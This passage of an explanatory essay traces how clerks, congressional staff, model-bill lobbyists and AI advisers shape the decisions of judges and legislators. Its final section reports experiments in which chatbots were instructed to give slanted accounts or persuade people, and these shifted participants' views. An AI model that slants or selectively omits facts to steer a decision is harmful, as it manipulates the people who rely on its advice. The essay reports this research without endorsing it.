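If the court agrees to hear the tenant, a clerk may write a bench memo, which prepares the judge for the hearing by summarising the facts and arguments. Justice Louis Brandeis refused bench memos because he thought he owed the lawyers "a judicial mind unscratched by the scribblings of clerks". They became common after Earl Warren became chief justice in 1953, and by Ruth Bader Ginsburg's time they could include suggested questions for the lawyers and a recommended outcome.

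Johnson and colleagues used Justice Blackmun's papers to see how often he asked the questions his clerks suggested. The clerks usually ended their memos with a list of questions, and he ticked the ones he asked. In 40 cases, the clerks suggested 230 questions and Blackmun asked 94 (41%). The rate varied widely by case. He asked six of eight in *United States v. Brewster*, three of 11 in the 1974 case over President Nixon's tapes, and none in *Argersinger v. Hamlin*.

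Blackmun might have thought of many of these questions himself. But he tended to start preparing only a few days before a hearing, and by then he often had the memo. In one case a clerk had sent it nearly three months ahead. The clerk had therefore chosen what to emphasise before Blackmun looked at the case.

The 40 cases were the ones for which researchers on another project happened to have photographed the last page of the memo, so they were not a random sample. Blackmun was also an atypical justice. In *The Brains Behind Blackmun*, Garrow (2005) argues from the same archive that Blackmun gave his clerks more control over his thinking and writing than any other justice in memory did.

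The parties can also correct a judge misled by a faulty bench memo, even though they do not see the memo. If the clerk overlooks the photograph on page 87 showing that the tenant's message arrived, the tenant's lawyer can raise it in writing or at the hearing, before the vote.

### The vote

Peppers and Zorn made the first broad attempt to measure whether clerks affect votes. They wrote to about 1,000 former clerks, asking which party had been closer to their views at the time, and estimated the answers of those who did not reply. They then compared the clerks' politics with the justices' votes from 1953 to 2005. For a justice in the middle of the ideological scale, they estimated that replacing all-Republican clerks with all-Democratic ones raised the chance of a liberal vote from 39% to 52%. Moving from the most conservative justice to the most liberal raised it from 34% to 62%, which suggests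 that the clerks' politics matter almost half as much as the justice's own.

Clerks' influence is hard to measure because justices choose clerks who think as they do. Peppers and Zorn estimated that a typical clerk had a 51% chance of being a Republican if the justice was as conservative as Antonin Scalia, and a 12% chance if the justice was as liberal as Thurgood Marshall. They tried to account for this by including the justice's own ideology in the calculation, but one of their measures of it was fixed at appointment and the other was derived from votes. A justice who drifts to the left over 20 years will cast more liberal votes and also hire more liberal clerks. The fixed measure misses the drift, so the calculation attributes its effect on votes to the clerks.

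In *Legal Rasputins*, Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019) dealt with much of this problem. They matched the 1,599 clerks who served between 1960 and 2009 to political donation records and found donations for 72% of them. They scored each of these clerks from liberal to conservative based on the candidates they had supported, and compared the scores with 66,209 votes.

Their method relies on justices hiring clerks well before the clerks start work. If a justice picks next year's clerks this year, the choice can reflect what the justice thinks now but not an unexpected change of mind next year. The researchers describe a justice's voting in a given year as

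*votes = β × clerks' ideology + justice's ideology*

where β is the influence of the clerks. They then subtract the previous year's values from this year's:

*change in votes = β × change in clerks' ideology + change in justice's ideology*

Nobody can directly observe the change that the last term represents. But if the justice chose both sets of clerks before that change happened, it should be unrelated to the difference between them. In that case, when a justice's votes become more conservative in the same year as the clerks do, the clerks are the likelier cause. The researchers also allowed for steady trends in each justice's views, because a justice might foresee these when hiring.

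This reasoning fails if the hiring happens too late, so Bonica and colleagues surveyed former clerks and found that justices had hired them an average of ten months before they started. That is early, but some of the previous year's cases were already over by then. When the researchers kept only cases argued from January onwards, the estimate barely changed, though it became less certain. They also checked whether a justice's votes shifted before a set of clerks arrived or stayed shifted after they left, as they would if the justice's own views had changed. The link appeared only in the year those clerks were there.

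Few clerks had donated before their clerkships, so most of the scores are based on later donations. A year with a conservative justice might conceivably have made a clerk more conservative, rather than the clerk influencing the justice. Using only donations made within five years of the clerkship gave a slightly larger effect. Another check predicted each clerk's politics from facts that predated the clerkship, such as law school, but the result was too imprecise to be useful.

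The headline result is that a justice casts about 4% more conservative votes in the year with their most conservative clerks than in the year with their most liberal ones. This is a relative increase, not four percentage points. Justices voted conservatively about 47% of the time, so the difference is roughly two votes in every hundred. The effect was larger in some kinds of case:

| Cases | Relative increase in conservative votes | Approximate percentage points |
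|---|---|---|
| All cases | 4% | 2 |
| Reported on the front page of the *New York Times* | 17% | 8 |
| Rated legally major by experts | 22% | 10 |
| Decided by a divided court | 12% | 6 |

The figure for divided cases seems to measure how much more clerks matter in those cases than in unanimous ones. Based on the paper's coefficients, the effect within divided cases is closer to 9%, or four points.

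Peppers and Zorn's estimate of 13 points is much larger than Bonica and colleagues' estimate of two points for all cases. The two studies measure clerks' politics differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the lower one is more credible. When Bonica and colleagues analyzed their data without using the timing of hiring, their estimate rose by 70%, which suggests that this simpler method counts some of the justices' own changes of mind as clerks' influence. The two-point estimate may be slightly too low, because missing donation records make the measure of clerks' politics less accurate. The researchers think that correcting for this could raise the effect by up to 40%.

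Bonica and colleagues infer that clerks influence votes by persuading justices rather than by being handed decisions. Clerks' effect was concentrated in important and close cases, where clerks care most about the result and a justice may be unsure. They had almost no measurable effect in minor cases that bored the justices, which are presumably the ones justices would delegate.

Justice Lewis Powell's papers show that he changed his mind in *Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* after a discussion with his clerks. The case concerned a city's ban on showing films with nudity at outdoor cinemas, and Powell had at first sided with the city. Johnson and colleagues see nothing wrong with that change, and they are right as long as Powell weighed the argument himself. Justice Scalia often hired liberal "counter-clerks", apparently because he valued their different perspective. According to SCOTUSblog,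 the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn praised young clerks as the best medicine against "the hardening of a senior's mind and imagination".

The evidence for persuasion is weaker than it looks, because the study can detect a clerk's influence only when it has a political direction. If a justice let clerks decide every minor dispute about shipping contracts, liberal and conservative clerks might well decide them the same way, and the donation data would not reveal the clerks' influence. The absence of an effect in minor cases therefore doesn't show that justices decided those cases themselves.

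Slanted summaries can also influence justices in important cases. Bonica and colleagues count it as delegation when a clerk stresses the facts favouring one side, since the justice has left the reading to the clerk. They accept that a clerk could both shape the information and argue openly for a result, and they call their evidence on the mechanism suggestive. Their estimate suggested that clerks had more influence on justices who had them write first drafts than on justices who did not, but it was too imprecise to be conclusive.

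### The draft and its revision

After the vote, one justice writes the majority's opinion, which sets out the court's reasons. The vote has usually settled who wins, but the reasons matter because lower courts must follow them in later cases. If the tenant wins because seven weeks without heating is always too long, thousands of other tenants benefit, but few do if she wins because the landlord ignored a message that his phone had received.

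Clerks usually write the first draft of an opinion. According to Peppers and Zorn, Stevens was the only justice on the Rehnquist Court who wrote his own first drafts. Rehnquist, once a critic of clerks' influence, said that his clerks drafted nearly all his opinions and that the Court sometimes published their text with little change. Among federal judges as a whole, Above the Law's *Should Judges Write Their Own Opinions* (2016) cites one study that put the share who delegate drafting as high as 95%.

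Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who wrote his own opinions, thought it a serious mistake for judges to have clerks draft theirs. *How Should a Judge Be* (2016), a defence of judges who manage their staff like a chief executive, sets out his view that even heavy editing is "no substitute for writing from scratch", because people discover ideas as they write. A judge who edits a clerk's draft can improve its arguments but may never think of one that the clerk didn't make.

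As a clerk to Justice William Brennan, Posner apparently misunderstood his instructions and drafted an opinion in *Sanders v. United States* (1963) that reached the opposite result from the one the justices had agreed on. Bonica and colleagues report that Brennan and the other justices found the draft convincing enough to change their votes. The justices read and weighed the draft, so they did not delegate the judgment in the end, but they probably would not have reconsidered that result if Posner had followed his instructions.

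Judges can take back control by revising their clerks' drafts, but they revise in different ways. Rosenthal and Yoon describe an earlier comparison of drafts by Powell's and Marshall's clerks in the 1985 term. The researchers could recognise the individual styles of Marshall's clerks far better than those of Powell's, whose chambers put each draft through several editors. More editing makes the original writer harder to identify, but it doesn't necessarily change the argument.

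Rosenthal and Yoon wanted to measure, without seeing any drafts, how much clerks write. They counted 63 common words, such as "the", "also", "which" and "her", in the justices' majority opinions. Each person uses these words at fairly steady rates whatever the subject, so the rates should vary more for a justice who relies on four new clerks every year than for one who writes alone.

For each opinion, they compared the number of times a word appeared with the number they would expect from the justice's overall rate. If a justice uses "which" once in every 200 words, a 4,000-word opinion should contain about 20. They squared the difference, divided it by the expected number, and added up the results for all the words and opinions. The total gives a variability score:

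*V = sum of (actual − expected)² ÷ expected, divided by 63 × (number of opinions − 1)*

In the example, 22 uses of "which" would add 0.2 to the sum, while 35 would add 11.25. The sum also includes one count for all other words combined. A score of 1 means that word use varies no more than it would by chance. Every justice scored above 1, since no one's style is perfectly even.

The scores fit much of what historians knew. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote his opinions by hand and gave clerks minor tasks, had the lowest score of any justice, 1.78. Sandra Day O'Connor had the highest of the 40 most recent justices, 3.85. The score for the Court as a whole rose from 2.59 in the 1920s to 3.59 in the first years after 2005. Most of the increase came after 1950, when clerks began to do more of the drafting. As a check, Rosenthal and Yoon tested Posner and Frank Easterbrook, another appeals judge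 who wrote nearly all his own opinions. Posner scored 2.60 and Easterbrook 2.42, both lower than any justice then on the Court.

For individual justices, the score is much less reliable. Stevens wrote his own first drafts and scored 3.30, yet Rehnquist, whose clerks wrote nearly all of his, scored 3.01. The mismatch is larger for Harold Burton and Sherman Minton, who served together in the 1950s. According to Peppers and Zorn, Minton's clerks drafted opinions and Burton's did not, yet Burton scored 3.69, almost the same as Blackmun, and Minton scored only 2.31.

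Rosenthal and Yoon call their evidence circumstantial and offer some explanations for such results. Some people's writing varies more than others', some clerks imitate their justice well, and a careful editor can make several writers sound like one. Fashion may matter too, since a justice who serves for 30 years may change style along with everyone else. Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore analysed all of the Court's opinions in *A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court* and found that justices write more like their contemporaries than like justices of other periods.

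Even a perfect test of authorship would not reveal who made the judgment, because a justice can personally write an opinion defending a conclusion taken directly from a bench memo. The scores also do not measure whether clerks made the opinions better or worse.

O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy, Byron White and Blackmun had the highest scores since 1900, and Rosenthal and Yoon class all four as "swing" justices. Swing justices often decide close cases, and Bonica and colleagues found that clerks had more influence in those cases. This may be a coincidence, but if these four did rely more on clerks, they did so where a single vote mattered most.

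### Staff attorneys and other courts

The tenant's case would be much more likely to end in an ordinary appeal court, which cannot turn away most of its cases. The federal appeals courts in the United States cope partly by employing staff attorneys, who work for the whole court instead of one judge. They commonly sort incoming appeals and, in cases that seem not to need a hearing, recommend a result and draft a short ruling for a panel of three judges. The judges often issue the draft as an "unpublished" disposition, which does not bind later courts. Despite the name, the public can usually read it.

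In an appeal like this, the same person may screen the case, write the memo and prepare the first draft, with no hearing in between. If the staff attorney overlooks page 87, the tenant's lawyer has no chance to notice the omission from a judge's questions. All three judges may be working from the same summary, so their agreement is less reassuring than it appears. Careful judges still open the file, but the system exists largely because judges do not have time to read every file in full.

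No study like those of the Supreme Court has measured how often staff attorneys change results, and the same methods would not work well. The method Bonica and colleagues used depends on each clerk serving one justice for one year. Staff attorneys serve every judge on the court, often for longer, so a change in staff would not affect one judge more than another. The panels are also usually unanimous, which leaves few disagreements to analyse.

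Writing style is not much help in identifying who wrote an unsigned opinion. A program can compare the opinion with others that a judge has signed, but if a staff attorney wrote it, there may be no signed work to compare it with. *Using Algorithmic Attribution Techniques*, which tries to identify the writers of unsigned opinions from their wording, says that courts now issue such opinions even on highly controversial questions, and argues that hiding the author weakens accountability.

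Researchers face a similar obstacle in the Netherlands, where Nina Holvast has studied judicial assistants. Dutch judges deliberate in secret and the courts do not publish individual votes, so researchers cannot repeat the American vote studies there. They have to rely on watching assistants and judges at work and asking them what they do.

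## How staff and lobbyists write legislation

Few people expect legislators to write their own bills, and everyone who works in a legislature knows that staff, professional drafters and outside groups produce most of the text. Elected members exercise judgment by choosing what a bill should achieve, bargaining over its details and voting on it. They can do this well without drafting the bill, provided they understand what it will do.

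### From an idea to a statute

Suppose a member of the US Congress hears about the evicted tenant and decides for herself that landlords who take federal housing money should have to repair broken heating promptly. Her staff turn that decision into an outline, perhaps with help from lawyers for the committee that handles housing, the department that would enforce the law, and tenant or landlord groups. The outline raises questions she may never have considered, such as how many days "promptly" allows and whether a text message counts as notice.

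The best evidence on what happens next comes from *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman, 2013). Over five months in 2011 and 2012, Gluck and Bressman interviewed 137 congressional staff who help draft laws, most of them lawyers, and asked each the same 171 questions. The staff came from both parties, both chambers and 26 committees, and from the Offices of Legislative Counsel, whose non-partisan lawyers draft for the House and the Senate.

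Staff usually supply a broad outline or bullet points of the policy, and Legislative Counsel write much of the statutory language. If staff write only "promptly" in the outline for the heating bill and a drafter changes it to "within 60 days", the drafter has judged how long tenants may go without heat. The member keeps that judgment only if she or her staff notice the number and think about it.

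A legislator has a good chance to judge a bill for herself at the markup, the meeting where a committee debates and amends it. One staffer called the markup the place where representatives "actually negotiate the details". But in several committees, including Senate Finance and House Budget, members vote on a "conceptual" document that describes the bill in plain language, never on the statutory text. The full chamber votes on the text, but members often follow the committee instead of studying the bill themselves.

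Many legislators vote on bills they have not read. "Members don't read text. Most committee staff don't read text," one interviewee said, adding that even the best members work from summaries. If a bill's summary promises prompt heating repairs and its text allows 60 days, members who relied on the summary have approved the bill's aim but delegated the choice of deadline to whoever drafted the text.

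Staff also write the committee report, which explains the bill to other members, government agencies and courts. For spending bills, the report contains most of the instructions because, as one interviewee put it, "The bill is just a bunch of numbers."

The staff did not think this left them free to write whatever they wanted. More than 100 of the 137 said such explanations were equally reliable whether a member or a staffer had written them. They said that members approve what staff do, and that staff "don't keep their jobs if they disagree with members". But staff have reason to describe themselves as loyal, and a member can punish only the disagreements she notices. The threat of dismissal is also weaker for Legislative Counsel, who do not work for individual members. Gluck and Bressman point out that the people who write the statute may therefore be less closely tied to elected members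 than the people who write the report about it.

Drafters sometimes leave a question open. Nearly all the staff said they did so because members could not agree, and 77% said they did so because nobody knew the best answer. An agency or a court then has to decide. At the time, courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, under which they generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. (The Supreme Court abandoned it in 2024.) Of the staff, 82% knew the doctrine by name and 29% said it made them think about how precisely to write. Through their choice of words, staff were partly deciding how much power to give an agency, which is a serious political question.

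Judges can also read into a statute decisions that nobody made. They often assume that each word adds something and look up its meaning in a dictionary. The staff said they did not consult dictionaries when drafting, and that they sometimes included redundant words to satisfy interested groups. The second part of *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Bressman and Gluck, 2014) reports that staff repeatedly attributed the details of bills to who was involved and how Congress organises its work. Manning (2015) finds the survey illuminating but does not think it resolves the old doubt about whether a legislature has an intention for courts to discover. The same doubt affects accountability, because if a tenant asks why the law allows 60 days, the sponsor may not know and the committee may never have discussed it.

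### What senior staff believe voters want

Members also rely on staff for advice on how to vote. A chief of staff or legislative director typically gathers what the office has heard from constituents, experts and interest groups and turns it into a recommendation. The member gets a summary of her district's views that she can't easily check without paying for a poll.

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, tested how accurately these staff judged public opinion in their member's district or state. In August 2016 they emailed the top policy staff in every congressional office and received 101 replies from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. They asked the staff to estimate what percentage of constituents agreed with each of five policies, then compared the answers with estimates based on large public surveys and statistical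 modelling.

| Policy | Actual support across districts and states | How staff erred |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on gun sales | 73–95% | 91% guessed too low |
| Limits on carbon dioxide emissions | 50–82% | 78% guessed too low |
| Repealing the Affordable Care Act | 39–69% | All Democratic staff guessed too low, nearly all Republican staff too high |
| Infrastructure spending | 72–86% | Nearly all Republican staff guessed too low; Democratic staff tended to |
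| Raising the minimum wage | 57–90% | Nearly all Republican staff guessed too low; Democratic staff tended to |

The estimates of actual opinion are also imperfect, but not by enough to explain errors of this size. On carbon dioxide, the district estimates were within about seven points of local polls in an independent check, while 72% of the staff who answered were off by more than that.

Staff who had worked in Congress longer were no more accurate, and in general neither were those whose members faced close elections. Republican staff in tight races estimated support for background checks somewhat better, but those who expected their member to win by only two points were still off by about 43 points.

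The staff's errors were correlated with their own opinions. Staff who opposed a policy gave lower estimates of constituents' support for it than staff who favoured it, by 17 points on infrastructure and 36 on guns. Errors were also larger among staff who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other mass-membership groups, and in offices that received a larger share of their campaign money from the industries concerned. These correlations do not establish what caused the errors. A conservative staffer, for example, might seek out conservative groups and also misjudge the district, without either causing the other. Most of the business groups in the survey were also conservative, so the researchers could not separate the influence of business groups from that of conservative groups.

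They therefore added two experiments. In one, staff imagined receiving letters about a bill and were more likely to consider the letters representative of constituents when they came from a business than when they came from ordinary people. This is fairly direct evidence that the source of a message can distort a staffer's view of what constituents think.

The other experiment let staff answer privately about campaign donors. Half saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a union representative, and gave only the number who had offered them a new perspective on a policy that year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had donated to their member's campaign. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, which implies that about 45% of staff would have counted the donor group. However, there were so few respondents that the 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to about 98%. The question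 also doesn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the conversation.

The sample was small and leaned Democratic (54% of respondents, against 43% of all senior staff), and Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues did not measure whether the errors changed any law. Members might not judge opinion in their districts any better without staff, since earlier research cited in the study found that state politicians of both parties also overestimate how conservative their constituents are. But 80% of the staff surveyed called constituents' opinion very or extremely important to their advice, so a member who follows that advice may sincerely believe she is voting as her district wants.

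### Ready-made bills

Most state legislators have far less help than members of Congress. Many work part time, and some have almost nobody to do research or draft bills for them. An outside group can do this work instead by writing a model bill, a ready-made text that it offers to legislators in several states.

The best-known supplier is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists founded in 1973 to bring state legislators and companies together. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, describes how ALEC's task forces of legislators and company representatives draft the bills. About 2,000 legislators belonged at the time, roughly a third of all state legislators. They paid $50 a year, while companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000. ALEC maintained that legislators had the final say, but *The New York Times* found from minutes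 of ALEC's meetings that corporate members sometimes killed drafts that most of the legislators wanted.

ALEC also answers research questions and supplies expert witnesses. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that when he was a state legislator he enjoyed its meetings because he found new ideas there. He would take them home, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

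Hertel-Fernandez compared a leaked ALEC list of 231 enactments in 1995 with a survey of state legislators from the same year to learn which legislators use these bills. States passed more ALEC bills when their legislators were conservative and spent little time on policy compared with campaigning and helping constituents. The median state passed three ALEC bills. His model predicted about 14 in a state where legislators spent the least time on policy and two where they spent the most.

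A shortage of resources seemed to matter more where legislators already agreed with ALEC. The predicted gap between the least and most professional legislatures was 11 bills in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal, though the direct test of that difference was inconclusive. All these figures are rough because they cover 49 states in one year and rely on ALEC's own count of its successes. But records of individual sponsors in ten states showed a similar pattern, with conservatives, Republicans and junior legislators without leadership posts more likely to sponsor ALEC bills.

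This pattern fits Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's theory of lobbying, on which Hertel-Fernandez builds. Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly subsidise legislators who already agree with them, by giving them information and research that they lack the resources to produce themselves. A new legislator may sincerely want to make the state friendlier to business but not know which laws would do it, and the model bill provides them. She chose the goal herself, but whether she also made the more detailed judgments depends on how closely she examined the draft.

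### How software finds copied bills

Sponsors rarely say they used a model bill, so researchers look for shared wording. The largest search was *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity. Reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills. *USA Today* and the *Republic* then compared them with nearly a million bills introduced mostly between 2010 and October 2018.

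Comparing every model with every bill in full would have taken too long, so the software first looked for a shared keyword, such as "guns". It then reduced words to their stems, so that "walked" and "walking" both became "walk", and searched for a string of at least six words that appeared in both texts. It gave each pair that passed a score out of 100, based on the longest shared string, the number of shared strings of at least five words, and the number of shared strings of at least ten. The journalists counted only bills that scored at least 80.

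An invented pair of texts shows how this works. The model bill reads:

> A tenant shall not withhold rent on account of any defect in the premises unless the tenant has given the landlord written notice and the landlord has failed to begin repairs within sixty days.

The enacted version reads:

> A tenant may not withhold rent because of defects in the premises unless the tenant has given the landlord written notice and the landlord has failed to begin repairs within thirty days.

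Both would have the keyword "landlord". The longest shared string has 16 words, from "not withhold rent" to "the tenant has given". It counts as one string because stemming treats "defect" and "defects" as the same word. Without stemming, it would break in two and the longest match would be nine words. A second string, from "and the landlord has failed" to "repairs within", has nine words. The pair therefore has two shared strings of five or more words, one of which has at least ten.

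The software would treat the change from sixty days to thirty as trivial, but it could decide the tenant's case. She had waited seven weeks, so if her text message counts as written notice, she could withhold rent under the enacted version but not under the model bill. A legislator who made only that change may have thought harder about the bill than one who rewrote every sentence.

Rewording can also hide a copy. A bill could read, "Rent stays due despite any defect until the landlord has had sixty days' written notice to begin repairs." This keeps the model's policy almost intact but shares no six-word string with the model's text, so the software would discard the pair. The data scientist Joe Walsh built the Legislative Influence Detector on the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which lines up similar passages even if a few words differ, but it still needs some wording in common.

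### What the investigation counted

The journalists found at least 10,000 bills that legislators had copied almost entirely from models, and more than 2,100 of them became law, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The copied bills made up about one in every hundred the journalists searched. The journalists estimated that another 10,000 bills were probably copies but scored below 80. The true number must be higher, because many groups do not publish their models.

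Even so, model bills are not the usual source of state laws. *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2022) compared more than 1,000 model bills with over 2,400 state bills that challenged 12 national policies. Legislators more often developed these bills internally or relied on another state's legislation than on a model bill. This is evidence against the idea that lobbyists write most state law, though the study covers only one kind of bill. Borrowing from another state can also mean adopting choices someone else made, as Kingsland did with DeKalb's rules.

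The journalists also interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew they had sponsored a model bill. Twenty said they did not know the source or had written at least part of the text, and five insisted the bill was entirely their own work.

Thomas Murt, a Republican in the Pennsylvania House, put his name to 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator in the country, but was the main sponsor of only one. For the others, he relied on short memos that colleagues circulate to attract co-sponsors. These memos include neither the bill's text nor its author's name. After learning more about two of the bills, Murt said he would reconsider his support. One would have protected the company Crown Cork & Seal from asbestos lawsuits, and Murt said he would never support limiting victims' right to sue.

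A professional drafting office does not always give a bill a second review. The director of Pennsylvania's drafting office said it often copies from model bills and leaves the legislator to decide whether to use the result. In Wisconsin, the Assembly speaker's office sent the drafting staff a model bill on campus speech and asked that it be "drafted as stated".

Defenders of model bills have a reasonable case. A part-time legislator with no policy staff can either borrow a draft or leave the subject alone. Kingsland's city manager turned to ChatGPT for a similar reason, because he had no in-house lawyer. Allison Anderman of the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control, told the journalists, "This is how all laws are written." Some model bills required sex offenders to register with the police or made it easier for members of the military to vote, and a legislator who supports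 those aims gains little by writing a new bill from scratch.

Free drafts are not equally available for every cause. If landlords' groups offer a finished bill and tenants' groups offer only complaints, a legislature will probably pass more of what the landlords want, even when each member honestly weighs every bill that reaches a vote. Industry and conservative groups wrote most of the copied bills in the investigation, and an even larger share of those that became law. More staff would make legislators less dependent on such drafts, but the congressional survey suggests that staff can absorb the views of the same groups.

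### Checks on outside drafting

Outside drafting is tolerable largely because other people have to consider a bill before it becomes law. The bill needs a named sponsor, and it usually faces hearings, possible amendments and a recorded vote. Some of these checks work no matter who wrote the text, but others depend on people knowing who wrote it.

Accountability for recorded votes depends least on knowing who drafted a law, because voters who dislike the law can punish the members who supported it. Bill Meierling of ALEC argues that legislators who fail to represent their constituents will answer for it at the ballot box. But voters first have to understand what the law does. ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act makes people with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, seek money from a compensation trust before they can sue a company, though its name suggests that it would tell people which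 products contain asbestos. Seeking money from a trust can take months, and many people with mesothelioma die within a year of diagnosis.

To amend a bill, a member mainly needs to read its text. A member who sees that a bill makes tenants wait sixty days can propose thirty, whether the sixty came from a landlords' association or a colleague. Knowing the source still saves time, because the member can guess which clauses to read first and which other states have tried them.

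A bill's named sponsor is supposed to be able to explain and defend it. Jerry Sonnenberg, a Republican state senator who introduced the asbestos bill in Colorado in 2017, said he had not written it and left the explanation to "my experts". One of them was Mark Behrens, a lawyer who co-chaired ALEC's task force on civil justice and was a paid consultant for the legal reform arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Behrens had testified for the bill in at least 13 states. Sonnenberg told the journalists he did not know of the Chamber connection when he called Behrens as a witness.

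Hearings therefore depend heavily on legislators knowing whether a witness has an interest in the bill. Such a witness may be entirely right, but legislators who take him for a neutral expert will ask different questions. In several states they did not know that Behrens belonged to the organisation behind the bill. Colorado's legislature nevertheless rejected it twice, while a dozen other states passed it. In Colorado, one Democratic member questioned the bill's technical language, called it "a gift to defendants" and voted against it.

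Legislators and the public often cannot find out where a draft came from. The Center for Public Integrity reports that more than half the states keep files on how a bill was written confidential. Illinois does not reveal who requested a bill even after a member has introduced it. In New Hampshire, the advocacy group Granite State Progress (2017) supported a proposal to disclose which bills were model acts, noting that a similar process already existed for bills requested by state departments.

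A Wisconsin legislator proposed instead that groups such as ALEC register as lobbyists. Rick Esenberg of the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty objected that people should be free to say what they want the legislature to do without going through "a bunch of regulatory hurdles". This objection is much weaker against a rule that requires the sponsor to name the source of a draft, because the duty falls on the official who uses the draft, not the person who wrote it.

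Wisconsin already opens its drafting files to the public. In 2014 one of them showed that business groups had helped draft a bill making it harder to sue asbestos manufacturers. A year later Governor Scott Walker claimed his budget had changed the state university's mission statement by mistake, but the file showed that his aides had asked for the rewrite.

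## How an AI adviser changes a decision

An adviser can change a decision without recommending one. For example, a law clerk can leave a document out of a memo, and a lobbyist can supply a draft that nobody rewrites. AI advisers can do the same, and researchers have begun to measure the effects in experiments. Most participants have been members of the public, because judges and ministers rarely volunteer. The results are therefore better evidence of how AI influences people in general than of how strongly it influences officials.

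### Choosing the facts

In the eviction case, the judge disbelieved the tenant because an accurate summary left out page 87. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something similar in a side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid about 2,900 people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which they instructed to give some participants a more positive view of social media and the rest a balanced account of the pros and cons. The slanted version moved opinion in favour of social media by 0.168 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle of the range past roughly 7% of the other participants. Three weeks later, about 0.10 standard deviations of that shift remained.

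Slanted answers can also affect political choices. In Fisher and colleagues' *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without knowing which they had. In one task they played a mayor dividing money among public services. Those given a slanted model tended to move towards its side, even when it was not their own party's. Neither experiment separates the effect of leaving facts out from that of arguing for a conclusion, because a slanted answer does both.

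A good selection of facts can also improve a decision, since judges do not always focus on the right ones. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on algorithms that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. One study it covers found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so a high-risk defendant accused of something minor was often released.

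*Generative Gap Filling* cites stranger examples of how irrelevant circumstances may affect judges. In one study, favourable parole rulings became less common as a session went on and more common again after meal breaks, though other researchers dispute the explanation. In another, Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. A summary limited to the relevant facts might protect a judge from some of these distractions, but deciding which facts are relevant is often part of the judgment.

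### Starting from a draft

When an AI adviser supplies a draft, the official decides what to change rather than what to write, and every change takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. People with a more favourable attitude towards AI also corrected fewer errors.

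A judge with a finished draft has a similar incentive. Correcting a date takes a few seconds. But if the draft evicts the tenant because seven weeks was a reasonable time, and the judge thinks the real issue is whether her message arrived, the judge has to replace most of the reasons. Some of Kingsland's policies came from three-minute sessions, which left little time for such changes.

An official who reaches a view before seeing the advice may be less influenced by it. In one laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw an algorithm's advice, and changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. Some predictions must already have matched the advice, so the figure doesn't measure how much people resisted it, but it is evidence against the idea that people adopt whatever a machine suggests.

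Drafts also vary in quality from task to task. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a field experiment, public-sector workers used AI to find information in complex documents and to analyse data. Performance varied even within each type of task, and the study warns against using the output verbatim. An official cannot safely assume that a tool that did well on one report will do well on the next.

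### Relying on automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too much and discount evidence against it. It is a common worry about AI in courts, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the answer and were paid to get through many tasks quickly. All four that did not detect it used experts doing tasks that matched their work. Three other studies of experts on realistic tasks found only weak evidence of it.

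The best evidence on judges comes from the first randomised field trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The score combines nine facts about the defendant, such as age and criminal record. The trial, which was also the first of any such tool on judges, had a sample of 1,891. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but their error rates, measured by whether defendants reoffended, did not differ significantly from those in cases without the recommendation.

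Like Supreme Court justices' agreement with their clerks' memos, the 70% figure doesn't prove influence, since a judge would often have reached the same decision anyway. The other 30% does show that judges felt free to disagree. They may have been right to, because a separate analysis found that the PSA's recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own. In Virginia, a similar tool for sentencing affected judges less over time, whereas growing dependence would have increased its effect.

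Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. That conclusion is reasonable for risk scores but less reassuring about chatbots. A judge who receives a score still reads the file and hears the lawyers, and can compare the score with both. But a judge may read a chatbot's summary instead of the file, leaving nothing to compare the summary with. Unlike a score, a chatbot's answer can also come with a long argument for accepting it.

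### Persuasion

Chatbots argue very well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and several groups of people could change strangers' minds, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again.

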